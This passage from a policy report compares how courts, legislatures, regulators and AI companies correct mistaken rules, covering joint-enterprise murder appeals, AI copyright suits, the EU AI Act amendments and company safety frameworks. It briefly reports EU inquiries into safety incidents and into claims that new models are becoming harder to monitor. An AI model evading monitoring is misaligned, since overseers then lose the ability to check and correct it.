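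Not everyone agrees that there was a mistake. Later in 2016 the highest courts of Australia and Hong Kong considered *Jogee* and kept the wider rule.

### Most of the old convictions stood

Jogee had appealed in time, so the court set aside his murder conviction, and a new jury convicted him of manslaughter. People whose time to appeal had run out would need exceptional permission from the Court of Appeal, which would require them to show "substantial injustice", not just a change in the law.

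Defendants have 28 days from conviction to apply to appeal, according to *Criminal Appeals* (2025), a consultation paper by the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends legal reforms in England and Wales. A jury convicted John Crilly of murder after he took part in a robbery in which another man killed someone with a punch. His lawyers told him, correctly, that he had no grounds to appeal under the law as it stood. After *Jogee*, he applied more than eleven years late. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction in 2018, making him one of the few to succeed.

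The Court of Appeal set the approach in October 2016, in *R v Johnson*, when it looked mainly at how strong a case each applicant had that the corrected law would have made a difference. All thirteen applicants, from six cases, failed. 2 Hare Court (2016), a set of barristers' chambers in London, told practitioners that the large number of successful appeals some had hoped for would not follow. Prisoners could not easily avoid the test by going to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which sends suspected miscarriages of justice back to the courts. *The impact of R v Jogee* (Hewitt, 2023) explains that the Commission refers a case only if it sees a real possibility that the appeal will succeed, so it has to apply the court's test too.

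Alex Henry's case shows how much depends on timing. A jury convicted him of murder in 2014, two years after Jogee's conviction, for a killing in which a friend used the knife. According to *Autism and the criminal law* (Gerry, 2026), Henry threw a punch and his phone, then fled, and he was diagnosed with autism only after he was sentenced. This is an advocate's account, as Felicity Gerry was Jogee's leading barrister and drafted Henry's petition for mercy. The Court of Appeal refused Henry permission to appeal late and did not think his autism made a difference to his guilt. In December 2026 he was still in prison, and his case was back before the Commission.

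The test has a reasonable defence. Many people convicted under the old rule probably did intend serious harm, and a retrial fifteen years later, with faded memories and missing witnesses, may be less accurate than the first. Bereaved families also have an interest in knowing that a case is over. But the old juries had to decide only whether the defendant foresaw the violence. When the Court of Appeal refuses permission to appeal because he would have been convicted anyway, three judges are deciding what he intended, which no jury was asked to decide.

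The Law Commission now thinks the test may have become an obstacle to correcting miscarriages of justice. According to The Justice Gap, which reports on the justice system, the Commission complains that a practice hardened into a test, which the courts then applied inconsistently. Judges ask what harm the conviction still does in cases about trafficking victims and refugees, but in cases like Henry's they ask whether the trial would have ended differently. The Law Gazette reported that the Commission has proposed letting people appeal on the ground that the law has developed since their conviction.

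### The price of reaching back

The further back a correction reaches, the more people it helps and the more retrials, refunds and broken plans it causes. Judges consider this when deciding whether to correct a rule at all. In 1972 the Court of Appeal refused to reopen a dangerous driving conviction after a ruling that the offence required fault, because of the "alarming consequences" of letting everyone with such a conviction apply. In *Wayfair*, the Supreme Court counted it in South Dakota's favor that the state would not collect the tax on past sales. The dissenters in *Ramos* worried about the convictions the new rule would put at risk, and a year later the Court let most of them stand. It is hard to prove that judges would have left a rule alone if they had been unable to limit the consequences. But in *Jogee* the Justices corrected the rule unanimously and explained in the same judgment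 why most old convictions would survive.

If limiting a correction's retroactive effect makes judges readier to admit mistakes, the limits have some value even for people who care mainly about the victims of bad rules. But they also discourage challenges. Courts depend on losing parties to bring errors to them, and a litigant who can win a better rule only for other people has little reason to pay for the case. This is a good argument for the exception in *Defrenne* for workers who had already sued. Anyone who tightens a safety requirement for AI systems already on the market will face a similar choice about how far back the change should reach.

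Parliament can sometimes apply a correction to past cases when courts cannot. Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors charged hundreds of people who ran or worked in British post offices with theft, fraud and similar offences because Horizon, a faulty accounting system, showed money missing. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of 39 of the 42 people whose appeals it heard together, but hundreds more remained. After a public outcry, Parliament passed an Act in May 2024 quashing all those that met certain criteria, a step the Law Commission calls almost unprecedented. Ministers accepted that the Act might clear some people who really had stolen. Parliament could describe these cases in a statute because they all involved the same faulty system. A conviction like Henry's depends on what one person intended on one night, so someone would have to examine each case individually.

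## Why is correction slow, and can courts keep pace with AI?

In 2016, the UK Supreme Court's *Jogee* judgment ended a murder rule that had stood for 31 years, but the case itself had taken only about five years from the killing in 2011. When a bad rule lasts for decades, most of the delay usually comes before the case that corrects it. But even five years is a long time in AI, because companies can build, sell and abandon a product before an appeals court rules on it.

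### Where the years go

Thomson Reuters's lawsuit against the startup ROSS Intelligence led to what Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Fair use allows some copying without the copyright owner's permission, depending on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

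The facts come from Judge Montgomery-Reeves's (2026) opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a court's opinion. ROSS built a rival search engine that answered plain-language questions with passages from opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each with a question and several passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant", and took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes. Thomson Reuters sued when it found out, in May 2020 according to *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*, a preview of the appeal by the law firm Stevens & Lee.

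The table sets this case beside Zarda's, which went all the way to the Supreme Court.

| Stage | How the time passes | Zarda | ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| From harm to lawsuit | Waiting | A few months | Unclear |
| From lawsuit to the trial judge's last ruling on the question | Some of each | 4 years 11 months | 4 years 9 months |
| From there to the appeals court's ruling | Mostly waiting | 2 years 6 months | 1 year 7 months |
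| Until the Supreme Court agrees to hear the case | Waiting | 1 year 2 months | Not reached |
| Until the Supreme Court decides | Some of each | 1 year 2 months | Not reached |

The first stage is short when victims know what happened to them. Zarda knew who had fired him, and ROSS ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw. But an author whose book is one of millions in a private training set may not find out for years.

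The trial court took longest in both cases, and its time is the hardest to classify. The parties spend some of it collecting evidence that helps the judge reach a better answer, and some of it waiting or arguing about procedure. In ROSS the extra time did change the result. In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas largely refused to decide the case without a trial. In February 2025 he changed his mind, as ABA Journal reported, and ruled that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use. He then let the parties take the two main legal questions to the appeals court, instead of having to finish the case in the trial court first.

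The appeals judges heard argument on June 11, 2026 and ruled 110 days later. Those 110 days are about 5 percent of the time since Thomson Reuters sued. Judges also read the briefs before argument, and Bibas had to write two opinions, so deliberation took a larger share than that, but probably still well under half.

These figures leave out the years before a court is willing to change its rule. *Simonton* lasted almost eighteen years and *Apodaca* 48, although the main argument against *Apodaca* was available from the start. Opponents of *Apodaca* were waiting for different Justices, or for enough inconsistent rulings to accumulate. Faster procedure cannot shorten this wait, but it could help much more with AI, where the questions are new and few courts have a precedent of their own to overcome.

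### Why an early answer is hard to shift

In *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001), the law professor Oona Hathaway explained why courts are slow to correct mistakes. A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier steps as well as on present conditions. Stare decisis makes the law path dependent on purpose, since each court reasons from earlier decisions. Hathaway argued that a court's early answer can become locked in as people build on it and switching becomes harder. Large changes then come in short bursts, when a new kind of question arises or a higher court or legislature steps in. The order in which cases arrive also matters, because a court that had heard the second case first might have laid down a different rule for both.

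AI copyright law may be an example. The first case to reach an appeals court involved a small search engine whose maker had copied from its direct competitor. Judges deciding later cases about chatbots will start from an opinion about a very different product.

One objection is that bad rules attract more challenges than good ones. Paul Rubin and George Priest argued separately in 1977 that people harmed by an inefficient rule have more at stake in court, so they litigate more often. Judges then revisit inefficient rules more often, and the law improves even if no judge is trying to improve it. But this only works if victims can afford to keep suing and a court agrees to hear them.

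*The Evolution of Common Law* (2007), by the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer, examines whether case-by-case change improves the law when judges are biased. The answer depends on how judges change the law. In the paper's model, judges who dislike a precedent can distinguish it by making the outcome depend on an additional fact, though this takes them extra effort.

Suppose a judge who favors injured pedestrians rules that any driver going faster than 20 miles an hour must pay for an accident. A later judge who favors drivers cannot abolish the limit, but can hold that it applies only on wet roads and that 35 is acceptable on dry ones. Both judges are biased, but the law now accounts for the weather, which affects how dangerous a given speed is. Gennaioli and Shleifer found that this kind of change helps on average, because opposing biases partly cancel out and the rule becomes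 more precise. They called the result the Cardozo theorem, after the American judge Benjamin Cardozo.

Their companion paper, *Overruling and the Instability of Law* (2007), finds that overruling works less well than distinguishing. A judge who can replace the old limit moves it from 20 to 35, and the next judge moves it back. The limit keeps changing without taking any new fact into account, and it rarely settles at the efficient level. The Rubin and Priest effect does not fix this in their model. Gennaioli and Shleifer concluded that appeals courts have good reason to prefer distinguishing to overruling.

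The argument's weak point is the assumption that the added fact matters. In *Burnet*, for example, Justice Stone thought the distinction between the oil leases was only one of form. Shleifer later tested the idea with Anthony Niblett and Richard Posner. They studied 461 state appeals court decisions from 1970 to 2005 on when people can sue over construction defects that cost them only money. The law did not settle on a stable rule, and it developed differently in different states. Evidence from one area of law cannot refute a claim about averages, but it gives little reason to expect steady improvement within 35 years.

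### Do markets fix their mistakes sooner?

In *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor at Chicago, compared two mistakes a court can make about a business practice. If the court wrongly allows a harmful practice, the firm's high profits attract rivals, and the harm shrinks. If it wrongly forbids a useful practice, the precedent binds other firms too, and competitors cannot undo it. Easterbrook concluded that courts unsure about a practice should lean towards allowing it.

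The history of minimum retail prices supports Easterbrook. In 1911 the Supreme Court banned manufacturers from setting minimum prices for the shops that sell their goods. Economists came to think such prices could sometimes help customers, for instance by giving shops a reason to offer better service, but the Court did not overrule that decision until 2007.

Jonathan Baker, another antitrust scholar, objected in 2015 that Easterbrook was too optimistic about markets, because a dominant firm can often keep rivals out for a long time. If a court wrongly approves one firm's practice, the ruling also sets a precedent that lets other firms copy the practice.

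Easterbrook's claim about competition fits AI only in part. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, its customers can switch to another. But a novelist whose books a developer copied for training is not a customer, and neither is a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. Competition between developers gives these people no way to complain, and may push developers to copy more.

### A hundred lawsuits and one appellate ruling

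*Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) argues that courts are too slow to settle the legal questions that matter to the AI industry. It cites a count of 105 copyright lawsuits against AI companies. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and when the paper was written in May 2026, the case had more than 1,300 docket entries but was not close to a ruling in the trial court. In the first three months of 2026, the case moved from entry 1,082, about producing chatbot logs, to entry 1,266, about an expert's deposition. Over the same period, Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion.

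Wilf-Townsend worries most that the delay affects who wins. Most of these questions could plausibly go either way. While the cases wait, companies invest huge sums on the assumption that training is legal, and a judge who might have ruled against them in 2023 now has to consider what such a ruling would do to the economy. If the planned 2026 spending of four large technology companies were a country's GDP, it would rank 25th in the world. Wilf-Townsend hopes that the courts will find training to be fair use, so the argument does not come from a wish to see authors win.

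The rulings so far fit this account. In June 2025 two federal trial judges in Northern California decided cases that authors had brought against Anthropic and Meta. According to Ropes & Gray (2025), both found the companies' use of the books "highly transformative", which favors fair use. Judge William Alsup thought that training a model to write was much like teaching schoolchildren to write, and that authors cannot complain about the resulting competition. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison. He thought that a model that can flood the market with substitutes may well harm authors unlawfully, but that these authors had not presented the evidence to prove it. Alsup sent Anthropic to trial over pirated copies that it had kept in a permanent library, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Wilf-Townsend points out that this liability, the only major one for an AI company at that time,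 was for piracy, not for training itself.

ROSS lost on training, and it had no such investments to protect. A later Law360 article, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, describes it as defunct. But ROSS had a weaker case than the chatbot companies, since it copied from a business it was trying to replace. The pattern fits Wilf-Townsend's theory, but it would look much the same if the judges had ruled on the merits.

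Wilf-Townsend also makes the judge's choice look starker than it is. A judge who finds infringement can leave the product running and order the company to pay. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and kept growing. Still, US copyright law lets owners choose minimum damages of $750 per work, so a developer that copied five million registered books could owe at least $3.75 billion, which judges would also consider.

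The apparent disagreement between Pennsylvania and California over AI training is not a circuit split, because the California rulings came from trial judges, whose decisions do not bind other judges, even in the same court. The Ninth Circuit, which could bind them, has not ruled on the question, and Anthropic's settlement ended one case that might have reached it. The facts also differ. ROSS's system returned existing passages rather than generating new text. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and stressed that ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. A Ninth Circuit ruling in favor of a chatbot company could be consistent with that. Law360 reported that copyright lawyers nevertheless expect others to test the reach of the ROSS reasoning almost immediately.

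ROSS has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). It also reportedly plans to go to the Supreme Court (PayAuthors, *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review*, 2026). Wilf-Townsend expects the Justices to take such cases only if a real split or a ruling that threatens the industry forces them to. When the Justices do resolve a split, they usually do so within three years. If a second appeals court disagreed with the Third Circuit in 2027, the answer could therefore come as late as 2030, about seven years after the *Times* sued.

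### Two answers in a month

Courts can move much faster. In early 2026 the Department of War (the Pentagon) wanted to use Anthropic's AI model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On March 3 Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Because the department had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, the company sued in two courts.

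A federal trial judge in San Francisco quickly blocked the designation while the case went on. In August she ruled that the administration had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech, and she barred the administration from enforcing its measures, as CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported. Her written order came on August 27, and NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) said the government would probably fight it.

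The other case was about an exclusion under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, and went straight to an appeals court with no trial. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the exclusion on September 25, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. It found no evidence of a retaliatory motive, according to Anthropic's later petition. Twenty-nine days earlier, the trial judge in California had found direct evidence of such a motive.

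The D.C. Circuit ruled less than seven months after Hegseth's decision, while the ROSS case took more than six years to reach the same stage. Anthropic could skip the trial court in Washington, and in California it won temporary protection before the judge settled the merits. It could also pay for two lawsuits at once. Still, the 180 days allowed for removing Claude ran out on September 2, before the appeals court ruled. Wilf-Townsend, writing in May, thought that denying early relief would have left Anthropic with "a sustained wound".

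On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out its arguments. Anthropic says the majority gave the Secretary almost unchecked power over contractors and excused the department for skipping the notice that Congress required. It also says the majority gave an American company less protection than alleged foreign terrorist groups receive and overlooked Hegseth's public attacks on the company's "ideology". Finally, it says the decision conflicts with the California ruling, but this probably carries little weight because that ruling came from a trial court.

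The petition for rehearing was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought that the full court would probably rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are little evidence for predicting the use of a procedure that appeals courts rarely use.

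These two rulings do not form a circuit split either, because one comes from a trial court and the courts were applying different statutes. If the Ninth Circuit upheld the California ruling, two appeals courts would disagree about why the Pentagon acted. But that is largely a question of fact, and the Supreme Court rarely takes a case to settle the facts. Both rulings could stand permanently, with one court finding retaliation and another finding none in the same dispute.

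### Are general rules enough?

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at Nebraska, would leave most of this work to judges anyway. In *Law Proofing the Future*, he argues that old, general rules, which courts develop case by case, cope better with new technology than statutes written for it (Dickinson, 2026). For example, a duty to take reasonable care applies to haystacks, elevators and chatbots, and writing it doesn't require predicting the next invention.

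Elevators are Dickinson's best example. When they spread in the late nineteenth century, courts dealt with accidents by asking whether the owner had been careful enough. Legislatures wrote detailed rules about ropes, brakes and who could operate the machines. Minnesota required licensed operators, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people, which suited the operators' union. New York stopped women from operating elevators before seven in the morning. Courts could keep applying the general duty of care as elevators improved, but the detailed rules quickly went out of date.

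Dickinson applies the same reasoning to false statements by language models. Defamation law has never required that a person compose the words, and in 1983 a Georgia court held a company liable for a phone book misprint that turned a garage's slogan into an obscene joke. A developer could therefore be liable for designing a model badly, or for leaving a false claim in place after the victim complained. Courts have begun to apply the old law to language models. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a suit by Mark Walters, a radio host, over an embezzlement accusation that ChatGPT had invented about him. The case took about two years and required no new statute.

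Walters's case and ROSS are evidence that courts can apply general rules to new technology, but poor evidence that they will do so soon. Fair use is the kind of flexible standard that Dickinson recommends, yet more than 100 lawsuits have produced only one appellate ruling on it, about a type of AI that is not the leading companies' main product. Settlements like Anthropic's also keep cases from reaching an appeals court.

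Where fault is hard to trace, as when a self-driving car swerves to avoid something that isn't there, Dickinson describes several approaches courts could take. They could leave the loss with the victim, make the manufacturer pay regardless of fault, presume the manufacturer was careless unless it proves otherwise, or compare the car's record with that of human drivers and other systems. Dickinson says many of these could work, but a company still cannot tell which one a court will choose, and courts in different states may choose differently. Wilf-Townsend thinks such uncertainty could keep useful AI tools out of health care altogether.

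Dickinson's own account of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act offers support for both sides of the debate over whether courts can keep pace with technology. Congress passed the Act in 1986 to target hackers who broke into government and financial systems, and in 1996 extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. The Act made it a crime to "exceed authorized access", but it was unclear whether an employee who checked personal email at work, against company policy, had broken federal law. Appeals courts disagreed for decades before the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in 2021 that misusing information one is entitled to see is not a crime under the Act.

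Dickinson blames the lawmakers, who wrote a statute about one technology and could not foresee how people would use that technology. But the phrase that caused the trouble was vague, not technical, and Dickinson wants courts to interpret vague phrases. Courts took 25 years after the 1996 amendment to settle what this one meant. A narrower statute might have needed replacing sooner, but office workers would have known what it prohibited.

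Wilf-Townsend wants lawmakers to rely less on private lawsuits. The alternatives include agency rules, independent auditors, and clear safe harbors, which protect companies that follow stated steps. Judges could also speed up cases instead of waiting for a complete factual record. Dickinson has a strong reply, which is that US agencies have to analyze costs and benefits, answer public comments and prepare for lawsuits each time they make a rule, so many avoid updating rules at all. Legal scholars call this ossification. A clear safe harbor for AI would settle a question years before the courts could, but companies would then plan around it. If the agency took years to notice that the test behind the safe harbor no longer worked, it would face the same pressure from companies' reliance that Wilf-Townsend fears in the courts.

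## How do AI oversight bodies revise their standards now?

Some AI oversight bodies have changed their standards within weeks, while others have taken years to finish a first version. Much of the difference comes from where the standard is written. Lawmakers have to vote on a change to a statute, but an agency can rewrite its own guidance and a company its own policy. Unlike the loser of a lawsuit, people outside these bodies almost never have a right to demand a review.

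### Who can change the EU's AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans some uses of AI. It sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, and places separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots.

*Article 112* of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to assess once a year whether the lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing. The Commission must report its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit. It must also review the Act more widely by August 2028 and every four years after that. It has already adopted its first yearly report.

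The European Commission can change some details of the EU's AI Act itself, through a delegated act. The change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Lawmakers granted most of these powers for five years from August 2024, and the powers renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. For any other change, the Commission has to propose an amending law, which Parliament and the Council must both pass.

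The Commission can use this method to change, for example, the threshold for the strictest duties on general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The threshold uses computing power as a proxy for capability because computing power is easier to measure.

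The EU's regulatory threshold for AI model providers dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The Commission could make the change through a delegated act, which needs no new law, so the legal procedure does not explain its hesitation.

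Part of the difficulty may be that people disagree about what the threshold is for. If its purpose is to single out the few most advanced models, it is outdated and should be raised. If its purpose is to catch every model that could do serious harm, raising it would exempt dangerous models from the duties, because a 10^25 model doesn't become safer when stronger models arrive.

Under the Act, a Scientific Panel of independent experts can also send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a particular model. The Commission may then apply the strict duties to that model even if it falls below the threshold. This corrects the result for one model without changing the rule.

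Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, thinks this concentration of power is the Act's main weakness. In his Network Law Review article *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, he scored eight EU digital laws against fourteen criteria for adaptability. In all eight, only the Commission can start a revision. Six contain phrases such as "where appropriate", which turn a required review into an optional one. The AI Act requires the Commission to propose changes "if necessary", taking account of new technology and risks, but the Commission decides when they are necessary. Schrepel would let national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups trigger a review once a preset threshold is met.

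Much of this criticism is right, but the Commission's monopoly on proposing laws is not specific to AI, because the EU treaties let almost nobody else propose them. Article 7(3) of the Act lets the Commission remove a use from the high-risk list if the use no longer poses a significant risk, so Schrepel is wrong to say that the Commission can only add uses.

### The wait for technical standards

The EU AI Act describes its duties for high-risk systems in general terms. A system must be accurate and robust, for example, and its developer must manage the risks. The detail comes from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. If a company follows one of these standards, regulators presume that it complies with the part of the Act the standard covers.

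The Commission asked two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for the high-risk standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. According to European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they missed the first deadline, in April 2025. The Commission updated its request in June 2025 and gave them until August, but they missed that deadline too. The first standard, on how organisations that provide AI systems should manage quality, came out in October 2026, three years and five months after the request and eighteen months after the original deadline. The rest were still under development.

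The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. Instead, it points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to meet the Act's duties. Following the code does not bring the same presumption of compliance.

### An amendment with six days to spare

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. Companies would have had to meet them without standards and, in some countries, without a working regulator. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. That was seven months after the first missed deadline.

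Parliament adopted amendments in March 2026 and the agreed text on June 16, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council approved the text on June 29, the two presidents signed it on July 8, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). European Parliament Research's timeline gives May 29 as the adoption date, but neither institution had held its final vote by then.

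The regulation entered into force on July 27, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. It took eight months, which is fast for the EU, where the original Act took more than three years to pass. The deadline probably sped up the process.

The regulation delayed the rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, by sixteen months, to December 2, 2027. It delayed the rules for AI built into products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, by a year, to August 2, 2028. The lawmakers explained that standards, guidance and national authorities had all arrived late. In this report's terms, they were correcting their own mistaken forecast of when everyone would be ready.

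The Commission had proposed that the rules start to apply some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than the two new dates. Parliament and the Council kept only the fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date. The Commission's condition would also have given some control over the timetable to the people writing the standards, many of whom work for companies that the rules will bind. But if the standards are still missing in December 2027, the EU will face the same choice again.

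The delay also exempts more systems from the rules. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin does not have to comply unless its developer significantly changes its design. If a company sells even one unit of a model before then, it can keep selling more units of that model afterward. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale indefinitely without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption may matter less for software that developers update often, depending on which updates regulators treat as significant.

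Some of the amendments changed the rules themselves. One narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which decides whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. Features that serve only convenience or performance no longer qualify. Another replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning. The lawmakers cited consultations with "stakeholders" and the burden on smaller firms. A body that learns mainly from the companies it regulates will hear more about rules that are too strict than about rules that are too weak, just as an appeals court hears mainly about errors against one side when only that side can appeal.

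One change made the Act stricter. Since December 2, 2026, it has prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Developers of general image tools break the ban if people can easily make such images with their product and it lacks reasonable safeguards. Parliament and the Council added the ban, which was not in the Commission's proposal, because "nudification" apps had spread since they passed the Act. So the other institutions can correct a gap the Commission overlooked, but only once the Commission has proposed changing the law.

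### Did Brussels only buy time?

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, that the amendments to it are mostly cosmetic, and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

The EU mainly changed the timetable for the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems and left the core duties in place. It is unclear whether it should have cut them. No company has yet had to meet these duties, so nobody has evidence from practice that they are too heavy or that they protect anyone. Lawmakers changed the timetable in response to known facts, but rewriting the duties would have meant replacing one forecast of their effects with another.

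Other critics fear that the EU will be too lenient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on an open letter that asks EU leaders to fully enforce the rules on the most advanced models. The signatories include several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. A regulator that cannot check these claims also has poor evidence for deciding whether a standard needs to change.

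The duties on general-purpose models took effect on time, in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Code of Practice sets out these duties in detail and is much easier to revise than the Act. The Commission must monitor whether the code achieves its aims and publish its view of whether the code is adequate. The 2026 regulation removed the Commission's power to give the code formal legal approval, on the ground that the code has limited legal effect.

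In November 2026, Uuk recounts, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers could give it grounds to revise the code, but nobody outside the Commission can require it to do so. The Advisory Forum, through which companies and civil society groups advise the Commission, adopted its rules of procedure only that month, more than two years after the Act entered into force.

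The procedures closest to an appeal can correct a wrong result in a single case, but they don't change the standard behind it. Under the 2026 regulation, a national authority that suspects a company of breaking the rules can ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the largest AI developers, to look into it. The Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines to act. If the Office closes an investigation because the company has promised to comply, it can reopen the case when the facts materially change or it learns that the company misled it.

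### Nineteen days in Washington

US federal standards for advanced AI rest mostly on the president's authority, so each new president can change them. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new mission that puts more weight on innovation and national security. These changes followed an election rather than a finding that the old approach had failed. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and can rewrite its guidance without Congress's approval.

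In early June 2026, Trump issued Executive Order 14409. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, it called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order created the basis for a workable system but should have made it mandatory.

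Within days the government used compulsion anyway. On June 12 the Commerce Department used its export powers to halt foreign use of Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw them, and they returned on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. The day after the directive, Hendrix (2026) wrote in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* that it was further evidence that companies and others need more stable regulation.

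Nineteen days is faster than any court correction in this report. The D.C. Circuit needed more than six months to rule on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, even though it hurried. Export controls can change quickly partly because Congress exempted them from the public comment and most of the court review that other federal rules face.

But the administration has not published the testing framework. Conner points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers, who may see it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Without a published framework, outsiders cannot judge whether the mistake was the withdrawal or the return. Washington's reversal therefore gives others very little to learn from, whereas a court that reverses itself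 usually explains why, and later courts can use the explanation.

### Yearly reviews in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must review the framework at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and requires a similar yearly review.

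The companies revise the standard themselves, and the state only makes sure that they do it regularly and in public. The state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework. But a company that finds a promise inconvenient can change the framework first, and the law doesn't require its justification for the change to be a good one.

California also has a procedure for revising which models SB 53 covers. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that could go out of date as the EU's has. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions. Only the legislature can act on this advice, but the requirement is useful because it makes someone other than the lawmakers who chose the threshold review it.

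### How companies rewrite their own rules

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Both companies have revised them substantially since 2023.

| Version | Date | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | September 2023 | Promised to pause training if safeguards fell behind what the models could do |
| OpenAI beta | December 2023 | Tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy |
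| Anthropic 2.0 | October 2024 | Lengthened the longest gap between certain tests from three months to six |
| OpenAI 2 | April 2025 | Stopped tracking persuasion, and allowed adjusted safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| Anthropic 2.2 | May 2025 | Removed some insiders from the threats its stricter security standard must withstand |
| Anthropic 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the unilateral commitments to pause |

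Major versions came thirteen to sixteen months apart, and smaller changes came faster. Anthropic released version 2.2 only about six weeks after version 2.1.

The companies' own staff supply most of the evidence for these changes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose a revision, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the board's members. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Customers, governments and people whom a model might harm can complain in public, but they have no right to a hearing or an answer.

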